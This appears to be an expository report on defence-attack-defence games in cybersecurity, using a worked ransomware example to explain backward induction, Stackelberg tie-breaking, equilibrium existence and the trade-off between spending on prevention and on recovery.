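# Defence-attack-defence games in cybersecurity: prevention, observed attack and recovery

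## What are the three moves, and who knows what at each one?

A defence-attack-defence game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an organisation that owns a computer system and a party that may attack it. The organisation moves first by spending money on protection. The attacker sees that protection and decides whether and how to attack. If the attack does damage, the organisation then repairs what it can. Analysts use the model to decide together what to buy before an attack and what to do after one, because each decision affects the other. For example, a firm that can recover cheaply may need less protection.

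The vocabulary comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices. The model has two players, a defender and an attacker. By convention in this literature, the defender is "she" and the attacker is "he", even when they are a company and a gang. Each player has a set of possible actions and a payoff, a number for each possible outcome that is higher the more the player prefers it.

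### The moves

The defender moves first. She chooses preventive controls, such as firewalls, staff training and prompt patching, to make an attack less likely or less likely to succeed. In the same move she can buy recovery capacity, such as tested backups kept disconnected from the network. Backups don't keep intruders out, but they belong in this move because she cannot make them once an intruder has encrypted her files.

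The attacker then chooses which attack to launch, and can always choose none. The probability that an attack succeeds depends on what both players have done. If it succeeds, the defender chooses how to recover, by restoring her systems, rebuilding them or perhaps paying a ransom.

The defender's first move can limit its options in the last one. *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (Helfrich and Grass, 2026) models an authority that looks after many German hospitals. Before any attack, the authority can strengthen the hospitals' IT systems, arrange for one hospital to lend capacity to another, and set up reserves, for instance by storing older medical devices that still work. An attack then disables some of the IT, and the authority reschedules treatments. It can use the reserves and lending agreements only if it arranged them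 before the attack. Otherwise, each hospital has to manage within its ordinary capacity.

### A ransomware example

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Suppose a firm faces one attacker who might use it. The firm has four possible opening moves. All amounts are in thousands of euros.

| Opening move | Cost of the move | Chance that an attack succeeds | Further loss after a success if she pays | Further loss after a success if she restores |
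|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 70 | 100 |
| Harden the systems | 20 | 0.25 | 70 | 100 |
| Keep offline backups | 15 | 0.8 | 70 | 50 |
| Do both | 35 | 0.25 | 70 | 50 |

An attack costs the attacker 10, whether or not it works. A victim who pays loses 70, of which 60 is the ransom and 10 is disruption. The ransom is the attacker's only income, so he earns nothing if she restores her systems instead, however much the restoration costs her.

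The example is simplified in that payment always brings the files back, offline backups always survive, and the attacker neither steals data nor attacks again. The ransom is also fixed at 60, whereas a real attacker would choose the amount.

### Payoffs and expected utility

Each ending of the game has a payoff for each player. If the firm hardens its systems, suffers a successful attack and pays the ransom, it is down 90 (20 for hardening and 70 afterwards), while the attacker is up 50. If the same firm restores its systems instead of paying, it is down 120 and the attacker is down 10. The game is not zero-sum, because the defender's losses do not equal the attacker's gains. Helfrich and Grass, by contrast, assume directly opposed aims, with an attacker who wants to do the hospitals as much harm as he can. That assumption is reasonable for a saboteur but poor for an extortionist, who gains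 from damage only if someone pays him to undo it.

Because outcomes depend partly on chance, players usually compare choices by expected utility, the average value of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. Rios and Rios Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, write the defender's utility as u(d1, s, d2), where d1 is her opening move, s is how far the attack succeeded, and d2 is her recovery action. The attacker's utility depends on his attack a, on s, and on d2, which the defender has not yet chosen when he attacks.

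Let p be the chance that attack a succeeds against opening move d1, and let s be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The defender's expected utility is then

p × u(d1, 1, d2) + (1 − p) × u(d1, 0, d2).

The recovery action d2 can differ between the two terms because the defender chooses it after she learns s. A recovery plan is a rule that gives a recovery action for every outcome she might observe. For illustration, suppose a firm hardens its systems, keeps no backups and plans to restore after any successful attack. If the attacker strikes, the firm's expected utility is 0.25 × (−120) + 0.75 × (−20) = −45. The attacker's is −10, because he bears the cost of the attack and receives no ransom.

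This calculation sets utility equal to the negative of the monetary loss, which suits a firm that can absorb any loss in the table. If a loss of 100 would bankrupt a firm, the firm should count it as more than ten times as bad as a loss of 10. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) therefore converts total costs into utility with a function that reflects the organisation's attitude to risk.

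*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) works through a small three-move game in which both sides choose levels from 0 to 3, and an attack succeeds only if its level exceeds that of the defence. The defender's best opening move is level 3, which gives her a utility of exactly 0. At the paper's price of 50 per level, that defence should cost 150. The result makes sense only because her utility counts the cost of the later defence and not of the opening one. A model that treats prevention as free will naturally recommend as much of it as possible.

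### What each player has seen

The defender moves first, without having observed the attacker. She knows her own costs and has some estimate of what he wants and how often his attacks would work.

In the basic model, the attacker observes the defender's whole opening move, so in the example he knows whether the firm hardened its systems and whether it keeps offline backups. He has to predict the recovery action, which has not happened yet. Standard game theory lets him do this by assuming common knowledge, meaning that both players know the payoffs and probabilities, know that the other knows them, and so on. He can then work out what the defender will do from her point of view. The players can solve the whole game this way by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge. It is used to advise only the defender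 and treats the attacker's choice as uncertain.

At the last move the defender knows what she bought and whether the attack succeeded. The literature is not quite uniform about what else she knows. For Rios and Rios Insua the recovery action depends on the opening move and the degree of success, and nothing more. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, let her see the attack itself as well. In the ransomware example this makes no difference, because there is only one kind of attack and a success reveals it. (A failed attack and no attack may look the same to the firm, but neither leaves anything to repair.)

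The attacker could have two options: encrypt the files, or encrypt them and also plant a hidden way back in. A defender who sees only that her files are locked would then have to use the same recovery plan in both cases, because her plan can depend only on what she observes.

### Game trees and influence diagrams

A game tree shows every way the game could go. The ransomware firm's tree starts with four branches, one for each opening move. After each move, the attacker either attacks or stays away. An attack leads to a chance point, where it succeeds with probability 0.8 if the firm has not hardened and 0.25 if it has. If the attack succeeds, the defender either pays or restores. Every opening move therefore has four possible endings: no attack, a failed attack, payment and restoration. The tree has 16 endings, each with a payoff for both players.

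The tree also shows what the players know when they move. Since the attacker sees the opening move, he knows which of his four decision points he has reached and can choose differently at each. If he could not see it, a dashed line would join the four points into a single information set, and he would have to make the same choice at all of them.

An influence diagram shows the same game with one symbol for each decision or uncertainty instead of one branch for each possibility. Wang and Neil use rectangles for decisions, ovals for chance events and diamonds for utilities, while Banks and colleagues use hexagons for utilities. An arrow into a chance event or a utility means the item at the arrow's start affects it. An arrow into a decision means the player knows the earlier item when choosing, and Wang and Neil draw these arrows dashed to distinguish them.

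In the ransomware firm's diagram, a dashed arrow runs from the opening move to the attack. Solid arrows run from both of these to the oval for success, and dashed arrows run from the opening move and the oval to the recovery action. Arrows run to the defender's diamond from her two decisions and the oval, and to the attacker's diamond from his attack, the oval and her recovery action. Because the oval is part of both players' problems, Rios and Rios Insua describe the picture as two coupled diagrams, one for each player, with a shared node.

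A missing arrow also shows what a player doesn't know when deciding. Rios and Rios Insua also treat a game in which the defender knows how vulnerable her sites are and the attacker does not. Their diagram has an arrow from the vulnerability to her decision but none to his. Adding options makes a tree larger but not a diagram. With 40 opening moves instead of four, the ransomware tree would have 160 endings, while the diagram would not change. However, the diagram doesn't show the numbers, and Wang and Neil turn it back into a tree to calculate anything. They can do this only if the decisions and observations come in a strict order.

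### Neighbouring games

A defence-attack game leaves out recovery, so the analyst has to assume a fixed loss for a successful attack. For the ransomware firm, that would mean deciding in advance whether it pays the ransom, and the attacker's whole income depends on that choice. An attack-defence game leaves out prevention and takes the existing protection as given. An owner can use it to estimate how bad an attack could be, but not to decide what protection to buy.

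In a simultaneous game, neither player knows the other's choice when making their own. Rios and Rios Insua give the example of an aviation authority that decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights while terrorists decide whether to hijack one. The term refers to what the players know, not when they act, so a game is still simultaneous if the defence has been in place for a year but the attacker has learnt nothing about it.

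The best-known forerunner of the ransomware example falls between these types and is not a three-move game. It comes from *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), which *Orbital Escalation* (2026), a paper on ransomware against satellites, still credits with the first formal model of the problem. Organisations choose how much effort to put into backups, and in the same stage the attacker chooses how hard to attack and what ransom to demand. The attacker cannot observe the backups before he commits himself, so he responds to the backups he expects. Victims then decide whether to pay. The model leaves out preventive measures such as firewalls.

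### Where the model came from

Economists call a game in which one side moves and the other watches and responds a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. The idea is older than computer security. The three-move version came out of operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, where Gerald Brown, Matthew Carlyle, Javier Salmerón and Kevin Wood were looking for ways to protect infrastructure from terrorists. *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) presented two-level models. *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) later explained that attacker-defender models find a system's weak points, defender-attacker models plan its protection, and the three-level problem combines them.

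That combination appears in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) as a trilevel optimisation problem, a minimisation that contains a maximisation that contains a further minimisation. In the last move, the operator of a damaged electricity grid or pipeline ran what was left as cheaply as possible, which is not recovery in the everyday sense. Brown and colleagues conceded that "system operator" would have been more accurate than "defender". They also assumed that the attacker knows the system perfectly, and called this assumption strong but prudent because an attacker who knows less can do no more harm.

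Rios and Rios Insua kept the order of moves, but they gave the defender and attacker their own aims and their own estimates of the odds, and made the defender's last move an attempt to recover. They offered the three-move game as a building block for larger problems and named cybersecurity as a likely application.

David Rios Insua and a different group of co-authors made that application in the 2019 paper, which appeared in print in 2021. They split an organisation's security measures into a preventive portfolio, which the attacker observes, and a reactive one, which the defender chooses in response to the attack. They give the three-move game only a short formal treatment. Their worked example, a firm of 60 people and 90 computers whose competitor may flood its website with traffic, stops after the attacker's move.

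## How is the game solved when each side knows the other's aims?

Backward induction starts with the recovery, because by then the defender has nobody left to predict. Rios and Rios Insua write the whole procedure as a series of best choices. The defender's best recovery after opening move d1 and attack result s is

d2*(d1, s) = the d2 that maximises uD(d1, s, d2).

Here uD is the defender's utility, uA is the attacker's, and the star marks a best choice. The formula contains a complete recovery plan for each initial defence the defender might choose.

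The attacker has to forecast this recovery, and common knowledge lets him use the same formula. His expected utility from attack a is then

ψA(d1, a) = the sum over s of pA(s | d1, a) × uA(a, s, d2*(d1, s)),

where pA(s | d1, a) is the probability he gives to result s after those two moves. (Rios and Rios Insua let s vary continuously, so they write an integral.) His best reply is

a*(d1) = the a that maximises ψA(d1, a).

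The defender calculates her own expected utility, ψD(d1, a), in the same way from her own utilities and probabilities, and picks

d1* = the d1 that maximises ψD(d1, a*(d1)).

With this last formula, the defender evaluates each opening move against the attack it would provoke, rather than against one fixed threat. The two sides may assign different probabilities, since pD and pA are separate functions, but each has to know the other's figures.

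### The ransomware firm

The procedure gives the following results for the ransomware firm, again in thousands of euros.

| Opening move | Firm's best recovery | What an attack earns the attacker | His reply | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Pay (70 against 100) | 0.8 × 60 − 10 = 38 | Attack | 0.8 × 70 = 56 |
| Harden the systems | Pay (70 against 100) | 0.25 × 60 − 10 = 5 | Attack | 20 + 0.25 × 70 = 37.5 |
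| Keep offline backups | Restore (50 against 70) | −10 | Stay away | 15 |
| Do both | Restore (50 against 70) | −10 | Stay away | 35 |

The firm should keep backups but not harden its systems. With backups, restoring costs it 50 and paying the attacker costs 70, so it won't pay. The attacker foresees that an attack would earn nothing and doesn't attack. Hardening would cost the firm another 20 without preventing any attacks.

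The firm never uses its backups, and almost all their value comes from deterring the attacker. If he attacked regardless of the firm's move, the four moves would cost 56, 37.5, 55 and 47.5. Backups alone would save the firm only 1, and hardening would be the best choice.

The attacker needs to know little about the firm beyond whether it would pay, which depends on whether it would lose less by paying or by refusing. He doesn't need to know what the hardening or the backups cost, because the firm has already spent that money by the time he observes its defences. He needs to know even less in a two-move game. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who sees the defence and expects no later move can choose his attack without knowing the defender's utilities or probabilities, whereas she must know his.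 When the defender also has a recovery move, the attacker needs to know about her as well.

An example from the same paper shows how much the defender's knowledge of the attacker matters. A company worth 7 million euros chooses among ten levels of protection, and a successful attack destroys its whole value. Each level costs 50,000 euros more than the one below. The chance that an attack succeeds falls from 0.5 at level 0 to 0.05 at level 8 and 0.01 at level 9. The attacker gains 1.97 million euros if he succeeds and loses 0.53 million if he fails. Ekin and colleagues assume he likes risk, and find that he attacks at every level up to 7 and gives up at level 8. Level 8 is therefore the company's best choice, at 450,000 euros. With the same stakes, an attacker who cared only about his average gain would give up at level 5, where his chance of success is 0.2. The company could then choose level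 5 and save 150,000 euros.

### Threats the defender would not carry out

The ransomware firm might hope to save the 15 it spends on backups by buying nothing and announcing that it will restore its systems after any attack and never pay. An attacker who believes this expects to lose 10 by attacking, so he stays away, and the firm's total cost is 0.

This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The attacker would do worse by attacking a firm that never pays, and the firm can't improve on a cost of 0. But if he did attack and succeed, the firm would lose 100 if it kept its promise not to pay and 70 if it paid, so it would pay. An attacker who works this out will attack, expecting to earn 38, and the firm expects to lose 56.

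A Nash equilibrium can include the empty threat because each player's strategy is judged only by the outcome the two strategies produce together. Nobody attacks in that outcome, so the firm never has to bear the loss of 100 that it promised to accept.

A stricter test needs a fuller definition of a strategy. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) defines a strategy as an action for every point at which the player could have to move, including points that the player's own earlier choices rule out. The ransomware firm's strategy therefore consists of an opening move and a recovery action for each of the four possible openings, although it will make only one of them. This gives the firm 64 strategies and the attacker 16.

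A subgame is the part of a game that remains after a given sequence of moves. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain best replies in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. "Buy nothing and never pay" is not a best reply in the subgame that follows a successful attack on the unprotected firm. Backward induction rules out such strategies because it solves each subgame before the larger ones that contain it. Osborne states that in a game with a fixed end, where players see all earlier moves, the procedure finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

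Osborne's example is a business that might enter a market where an established rival would either fight it or give way. The newcomer gets 2 if the rival gives way, 1 if it stays out and 0 if there is a fight. The rival gets 1, 2 and 0 in the same cases. In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer stays out because the rival plans to fight. Once the newcomer has entered, however, the rival gives way, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Osborne calls the rival's threat "not credible", and adds that a rival able to commit in advance to fighting could keep the newcomer out.

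The ransomware firm with backups can announce that it won't pay, just as the firm without them can, but the attacker will believe it because refusing is then in its own interest. The 15 it spends on backups makes its refusal credible.

Such an equilibrium can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, each player knows the other's preferences, knows the other is rational, and reasons back from the end, which requires common knowledge. In the second, the players have learnt from long experience how people behave at each point, including points reached only through occasional mistakes or experiments. Osborne notes that this second interpretation doesn't require anyone to know the other side's preferences. It seems to suit ransomware fairly well, since a gang that has attacked hundreds of firms can learn how often those without backups pay. It suits a rare attack on an unusual target much less,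 because neither side has experience to learn from.

### When two choices are equally good

The ransomware example has no ties, but it would have one if restoring from backups cost 70 instead of 50. The firm would then have no reason to prefer either recovery action, and the attacker couldn't deduce which one it would take. If restoring cost 69, the firm would still refuse to pay, and its total cost would still be 15. If it cost 71, the firm would pay, the attacker would attack, and the total cost of the backup option would jump to 15 + 0.8 × 70 = 71, making hardening the better choice.

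The small three-move game in Wang and Neil, where players choose levels from 0 to 3, has many such ties. Every level costs the player who chooses it 50. The attack faces the opening defence and then the last defence, and each time it succeeds the defender loses 100 and the attacker gains 100.

The calculation starts with the last defence. Against a level 1 attack, the defender should spend 50 on level 1 to avoid a loss of 100. Against level 3 she would have to spend 150 to save 100, so she does nothing. Against level 2 she loses 100 whether she defends at level 2 or lets the attack through. Wang and Neil give each choice a probability of one half.

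The opening defence does not count in this last round. A level 2 attack that fails against a level 3 opening defence can still succeed if the defender then chooses level 0. The defender's last move is therefore more like a second defence than a recovery.

Against defence level 0, the attacker's best replies are attacks at levels 1, 2 and 3, which each earn him 50. Against level 1, only attacks at levels 2 and 3 earn 50, and against level 2, only a level 3 attack does. Against level 3, every attack loses 50, so he does not attack. When several attacks are equally good, Wang and Neil again split the probability evenly among them.

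| Opening level | Attacker's best replies | Defender's expected cost without the opening defence | Defender's expected cost in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 1, 2 or 3 | 183 | 183 |
| 1 | Level 2 or 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | Level 3 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | No attack | 0 | 150 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, adds the cost of the opening defence. Wang and Neil leave that cost out of this game, but their rules for longer games, later in the same paper, make the defender's utility depend on all her defences, including the first.

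Level 3 is still the best opening move in the full calculation, but its advantage over no defence falls from 183 to 33. Levels 1 and 2 are worse than no defence, because the defender pays for them and the attacker still attacks.

Even the remaining advantage of 33 depends on how the attacker chooses among equally good attacks. If the target is undefended, the defender loses 150 to a level 1 attack and 200 to a level 2 or 3 attack, and 183 is the average of the three losses. If the attacker picks the mildest of these attacks, the defender loses 150 with either no defence or level 3 defence. If he picks the harshest, level 3 defence is better by 50.

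The recommendation can even reverse, depending on how the defender breaks her tie in the last round. Suppose she always lets a level 2 attack through, which leaves her no worse off than stopping it. A level 2 attack then earns the attacker 100 against an undefended target, so he chooses it, and she loses 200. The same attack earns him 0 against an opening defence of level 3, the same as staying away. If he attacks in that case too, she loses another 100 on top of the 150 she paid for the defence. Her best opening move is then no defence, because she loses 200 instead of 250. Every choice here is a best reply at the point where the player makes it, so the same payoffs support one subgame-perfect equilibrium with full prevention and another with none.

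### How theorists break ties

When the follower is indifferent between actions, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes he chooses the one that is best for the leader, and a weak one assumes he chooses the one that is worst for her. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) describes the strong version as the standard solution for security games. The usual justification is that the defender, who moves first, can adjust her strategy very slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the action she wants.

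The ransomware example shows how the adjustment works. Suppose an attack cost the attacker 15 instead of 10. Attacking a hardened firm would earn him 0.25 × 60 − 15 = 0, and he would be indifferent. Hardening would cost the firm 20 if he stayed away and 37.5 if he attacked. If the firm could spend a few euros more and bring his chance of success just below 0.25, he would strictly prefer to stay away, and the cost would be almost exactly 20. (Backups would still be cheaper at 15, so this tie matters only to a firm that can't keep them.)

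Some theory supports the convention. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates a theorem of Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, under which the leader's best and worst payoffs from the follower's tie-breaking are equal in generic games, roughly those whose payoffs do not line up by coincidence. In such games, a leader who can randomise among her actions can get as close as she likes to the favourable result, even if the follower breaks ties against her.

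However, the ransomware firm has only four opening moves. If hardening is a product with one setting, the firm has nothing to adjust. Guo and colleagues find a related problem in security games that limit how the defender can assign her resources. She may be unable to induce the reply she wants, so the strong equilibrium can overstate how well she will do. They propose an alternative that assumes only replies she can induce, and show that it always exists.

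The pessimistic convention also has a defect, because it can leave the defender without a best choice. If the attacker always attacks when indifferent, the firm that can fine-tune its hardening needs to push his chance of success below 0.25. More hardening costs more, so whatever figure the firm picks, another slightly closer to 0.25 is cheaper. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that in the class of games it studies an optimistic equilibrium always exists, while a pessimistic one need not. It also warns that this doesn't by itself justify favourable tie-breaking.

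Some analysts avoid the question by assuming there are no ties. *Interdependent Security Games in the Stackelberg Style* (Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2023) studies several connected defenders who move together before the attackers do. The paper assumes throughout that the attackers have only one equilibrium response to any set of defences. It explains that without a tie-breaking rule, a defender would not know which response to expect, or which one the other defenders were expecting.

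A tie often means that the answer is sensitive to the numbers. Wang and Neil's ties exist because every price in the game is a multiple of 50. If each attack level cost the attacker 49, he would attack an undefended target at level 3, and the defender would lose 200. If each level cost him 51, he would attack at level 1, and she would lose 150, no more than she would spend on full prevention. No analyst knows an attacker's costs to within 2%. It seems wiser to solve the game with the ties broken each way, and to trust a recommendation only if it holds in every case, than to choose one tie-breaking rule.

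### When a solution exists and is unique

A game with finitely many moves and options, in which the players see everything that has happened, has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium. At every point the player has a finite list of options, so at least one is best, and a chance event only requires averaging over its possible outcomes. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (He and Sun, 2015) traces the existence result for finite games to the economist Reinhard Selten in 1965. The equilibrium is unique if backward induction finds a single best action at every point, as Osborne explains.

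The ransomware example meets that condition. In its only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the firm keeps backups and does not harden its systems. After an attack, it would restore if it had backups and pay the ransom if it did not. The attacker would attack only a firm without backups.

When the options form a continuous range, as Rios and Rios Insua assume, the "d1 that maximises" may not exist. In Osborne's example, a player names any number less than 1 and receives that number. There is no largest number below 1, so the player has no best choice. This problem does not arise if the ranges include their end points, payoffs change without jumps, and chance plays no part.

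The difficulty can return when the game includes chance events. Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?*, cite a four-stage game that Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson constructed in 1995, in which chance moves third, as it does in a game of defence, attack, result and recovery. Their game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium unless the players randomise. A five-stage game published in 2003, which He and Sun mention, has none even when they do. Both games were constructed as counterexamples, so they show only that a continuous security model needs some further condition to guarantee a solution.

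He and Sun give such a condition. Roughly, a solution exists if the random results are spread over a continuous range, so that no single result has a positive probability. A model can satisfy this if an attack can cause any amount of damage between nothing and total loss, but not if the attack simply succeeds or fails, because each of those two results has a positive probability.

The game is also easier to solve when the two sides' aims are directly opposed. Chen and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game of this kind has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which neither side randomises, even when chance plays a part. The defender also needn't care how the attacker breaks ties, because two attacks that are equally good for him are equally bad for her. Ties can matter to an extortionist's victim, because the attacker may be indifferent between two actions that cause her very different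 losses.

Analysts often make the options finite. Wang and Neil's rules require this, and Ekin and colleagues divide continuous ranges into steps for the simpler of their two simulation methods. A solution then always exists, but the size of the steps can affect it. In Ekin and colleagues' example, the risk-loving attacker would give up once his chance of success fell to about 0.06. The available protection levels reduce that chance to 0.10 and then 0.05, so to deter him the company has to buy slightly more protection than it would if it could choose any amount.

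## What should be bought before the attack, and what should be decided after it?

The ransomware firm buys recovery capacity before the attack and, if the attack succeeds, decides whether to take a recovery action. The capacity is backups, which cost 15 whether or not anyone attacks and cut the cost of restoring the firm's systems from 100 to 50. The action is restoring those systems. Buying the backups doesn't commit the firm to restoring, and it can still pay the ransom if that turns out to be cheaper.

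The firm buys capacity before it knows which attack will come, so that capacity has to suit every attack that might, whereas the action it takes afterwards only has to suit the attack that came.

Rios Insua and colleagues start with a single portfolio of controls that includes regular backups, firewalls and staff training. They note that controls differ in effect. A fire detector, for example, makes a fire less harmful but no less likely. However, controls with the same kind of effect can be decided on at different times. A detector and a call to the fire brigade both limit the damage, but the defender must buy the detector before the fire and can make the call during it.

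### One fixed response, or a plan

When they add the defender's last move, Rios Insua and colleagues write ep for her preventive portfolio and er for her reactive one. Let ψ(ep, er) be her expected utility from the two together, averaged over every accident and attack that might happen. Their formula is

(ep*, er*) = the pair (ep, er) that maximises ψ(ep, er).

This formula is correct if er stands for a whole recovery plan, with a response for each event. Read literally, it gives one reactive portfolio for all events, so the firm would respond to a fire, a flood of internet traffic and a ransomware attack in the same way. But elsewhere the paper writes the reactive portfolio as er | t1, …, tm, a, meaning the response given the accidental threats t1 to tm and the attack a. A defender who chooses among whole plans has many to search through. If she has ten possible responses and can tell apart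 five kinds of attack, there are 100,000 plans.

She can avoid that search by taking the events one at a time. Rios Insua and colleagues describe their formula as a global view and say they solve such problems sequentially, citing He and Zhuang's *Balancing Pre-disaster Preparedness and Post-disaster Relief* (2016). He and Zhuang divide spending between preparation for a disaster and relief after it. They use two-stage dynamic programming, which is backward induction for a single decision-maker, to find the best relief for each situation and then choose the preparation.

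Written that way, with t for all the accidental threats together, the defender's problem is

V(ep, t, a) = the largest U(ep, er, t, a) that any er in Er(ep) can give,

ep* = the ep that maximises the sum over t and a of p(t | ep) × p(a | ep) × V(ep, t, a).

Here U is the defender's expected utility once she knows what has happened, and Er(ep) is the set of responses still available after her opening move. Backups enlarge that set, but spending on firewalls may shrink it if prevention and response share a budget.

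In the literal reading, the defender picks the single response that is best on average across attacks, while the nested form lets her pick the best response to each attack before averaging. For a given set of attacks and probabilities, the nested form can never leave her worse off, because she can still make the choice she would have fixed in advance.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the firm in the ransomware example has no backups, and a successful attack is equally likely to be extortion or a wiper, malware that destroys files and leaves no key to buy. If the firm pays a wiper's author, it loses 70 and still has to spend 100 on rebuilding.

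| Response | Loss from extortion | Loss from a wiper | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 70 | 170 | 120 |
| Always rebuild | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Choose after seeing the attack | 70 | 100 | 85 |

The best fixed response costs 100 and the best plan costs 85, so waiting to choose the response saves 15 per successful attack. Assuming a fixed response also overstates the value of prevention. If an attack were certain, hardening would cut its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.25. That saves 55 on average if each success costs 100, but only about 47 if it costs 85. A control with the same effect and a price of 50 would therefore look worth buying under the fixed response but not under the best plan.

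The gain from waiting depends on how often the firm diagnoses the attack correctly. If it identifies either kind of attack correctly with probability q and acts on its diagnosis, its average loss is 135 − 50q. This is lower than the loss from always rebuilding only if q is above 0.7, so a firm that is right two times in three would do better to rebuild every time.

Backups that survive both kinds of attack remove the need for a diagnosis, because restoring costs 50 in either case and the firm should always restore. They save 35 per successful attack compared with the best plan without them, but would save only 20 if every attack were extortion. If an attack were certain to come and succeeded with probability 0.8, backups would save 28 on average and cost 15, so they would be worth buying even if they deterred nobody.

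### Dividing one budget

The ransomware firm chooses among four opening moves. A larger organisation has a budget that it can divide as finely as it likes, and Paarporn and Xu (2024), in *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, work out how it should do so. Their defender owns several computers and has resources X, which she divides between prevention and recovery and then among the computers. The attacker divides resources Y among the same computers. If he spends y on a computer and she spends x on protecting it, then

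chance that he compromises it = y / (y + x).

If she has also spent r on its recovery, then

expected time to recover = 1 + ε / (δ + r).

Here δ stands for the recovery resources the computer already has, and ε sets how much difference recovery resources make. The defender tries to minimise the total time that computers stay compromised, weighted by each one's importance, and the attacker tries to maximise it, so the game is zero-sum.

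Paarporn and Xu assume that the defender never sees which computers the attacker has compromised. She therefore can't direct her recovery spending at the damage, and has to set it at the same time as her prevention spending. In this report's terms, she buys recovery capacity but has no recovery action to choose.

The game provably has one equilibrium. Once the defender has settled her recovery spending, each computer's value to both players is its importance multiplied by its expected recovery time. The defender divides her total prevention spending, P, among the computers in proportion to these values, and the attacker divides his total spending, Y, the same way. Every computer then has the same chance of compromise, Y / (Y + P). The defender only has to choose P. Moving money from P to recovery raises the chance of compromise and shortens recovery times.

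We can apply the formula for the best split to a single computer whose importance, δ and ε are all 1, when the defender has a budget of 1. The entries below are the defender's expected costs.

| Attacker's resources | All on prevention | Half on each | All on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| 3.25 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.71 | 1.54 | 1.50 |

Spending the whole budget on recovery cuts the recovery time by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, whatever the attacker does. Spending it all on prevention halves the chance of compromise if the attacker's resources are 1, but lowers it only to six in seven if they are 6. For this computer, prevention should take the whole budget if the attacker's resources are 1 or less, and recovery should take it all if they are 6 or more. In between, recovery's share should rise with the attacker's resources.

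Even against a very weak attacker, the defender may do best to spend part of the budget on recovery. In Paarporn and Xu's example, with three computers and a budget of 1, recovery gets about a quarter of the budget as soon as the attacker has any resources. They remark that one might have expected it to get nothing. It gets this much because one of the computers starts with almost no recovery resources and would take 26 units of time to recover. Spending about 13% of the budget on that computer's recovery cuts the time to roughly 4 units. Their formula gives recovery the whole budget once the attacker has about 3.5 times the defender's resources.

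The defender accepts more break-ins in exchange for a lower total cost. This is sensible if the attacker will use all his resources whatever she does. But in Paarporn and Xu's model, the attacker's resources cost him nothing to use and he can't gain by staying away, so the defender can't deter him. The ransomware firm's attacker weighs his costs, so a measure that deters him can be worth far more than the damage it would prevent during an attack.

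### Spending the recovery budget after the alarm

*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) gives the defender imperfect information about which computers have been compromised. Each computer has a sensor that is more likely to sound an alarm if the attacker has compromised the computer. The defender sets her prevention spending first. After seeing the alarms, she revises her estimate for each computer and divides the recovery money accordingly, instead of fixing the division in advance.

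The game is solved by backward induction. After the alarms, a computer's share of the recovery money depends on the square root of the product of its importance, its probability of compromise and its ε, with an adjustment for the resources it already has. If a computer becomes four times as likely to be compromised, its weight only doubles. The first stage has no such formula and is solved numerically.

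Their main result is that better sensors raise the share of the budget that should go to prevention. They conclude that sensors cut the defender's cost mainly by encouraging prevention rather than by making the response more precise. A small calculation with their model suggests the opposite.

A defender has 4 to spend on two equally important computers. The attacker puts an effort of 1 into each, and a compromised computer takes 1 + 1/r to recover, where r is the amount spent on its recovery. Without sensors, the defender should spend a total of 2 on prevention and 1 on the recovery of each computer, for an expected loss of 2.00 units of time. With perfect sensors, she should spend about 2.28 on prevention, and the expected loss falls to 1.73. If she kept prevention at 2, the sensors would still cut the loss to 1.75, so nearly all the gain comes from spending the recovery money on the right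 computer. Because sensors make recovery money more effective, she can move some of it to prevention, but this reduces the loss by only another 0.02.

Sensors help most against attacks that usually fail. In a numerical example with two computers, Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues find the largest saving when one computer's chance of compromise is about 0.1. If the attacker is likely to compromise nearly every computer, spreading the recovery money evenly is close to the best choice anyway. But their model fixes the attacker's effort, so he can't shift it towards computers with poor sensors.

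Holding resources back has a similar advantage in Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an overview of these games, reports that resources a player places in advance are worth less per unit than those she keeps for the contest, because the opponent can see where she placed them.

### Responding while the attack is under way

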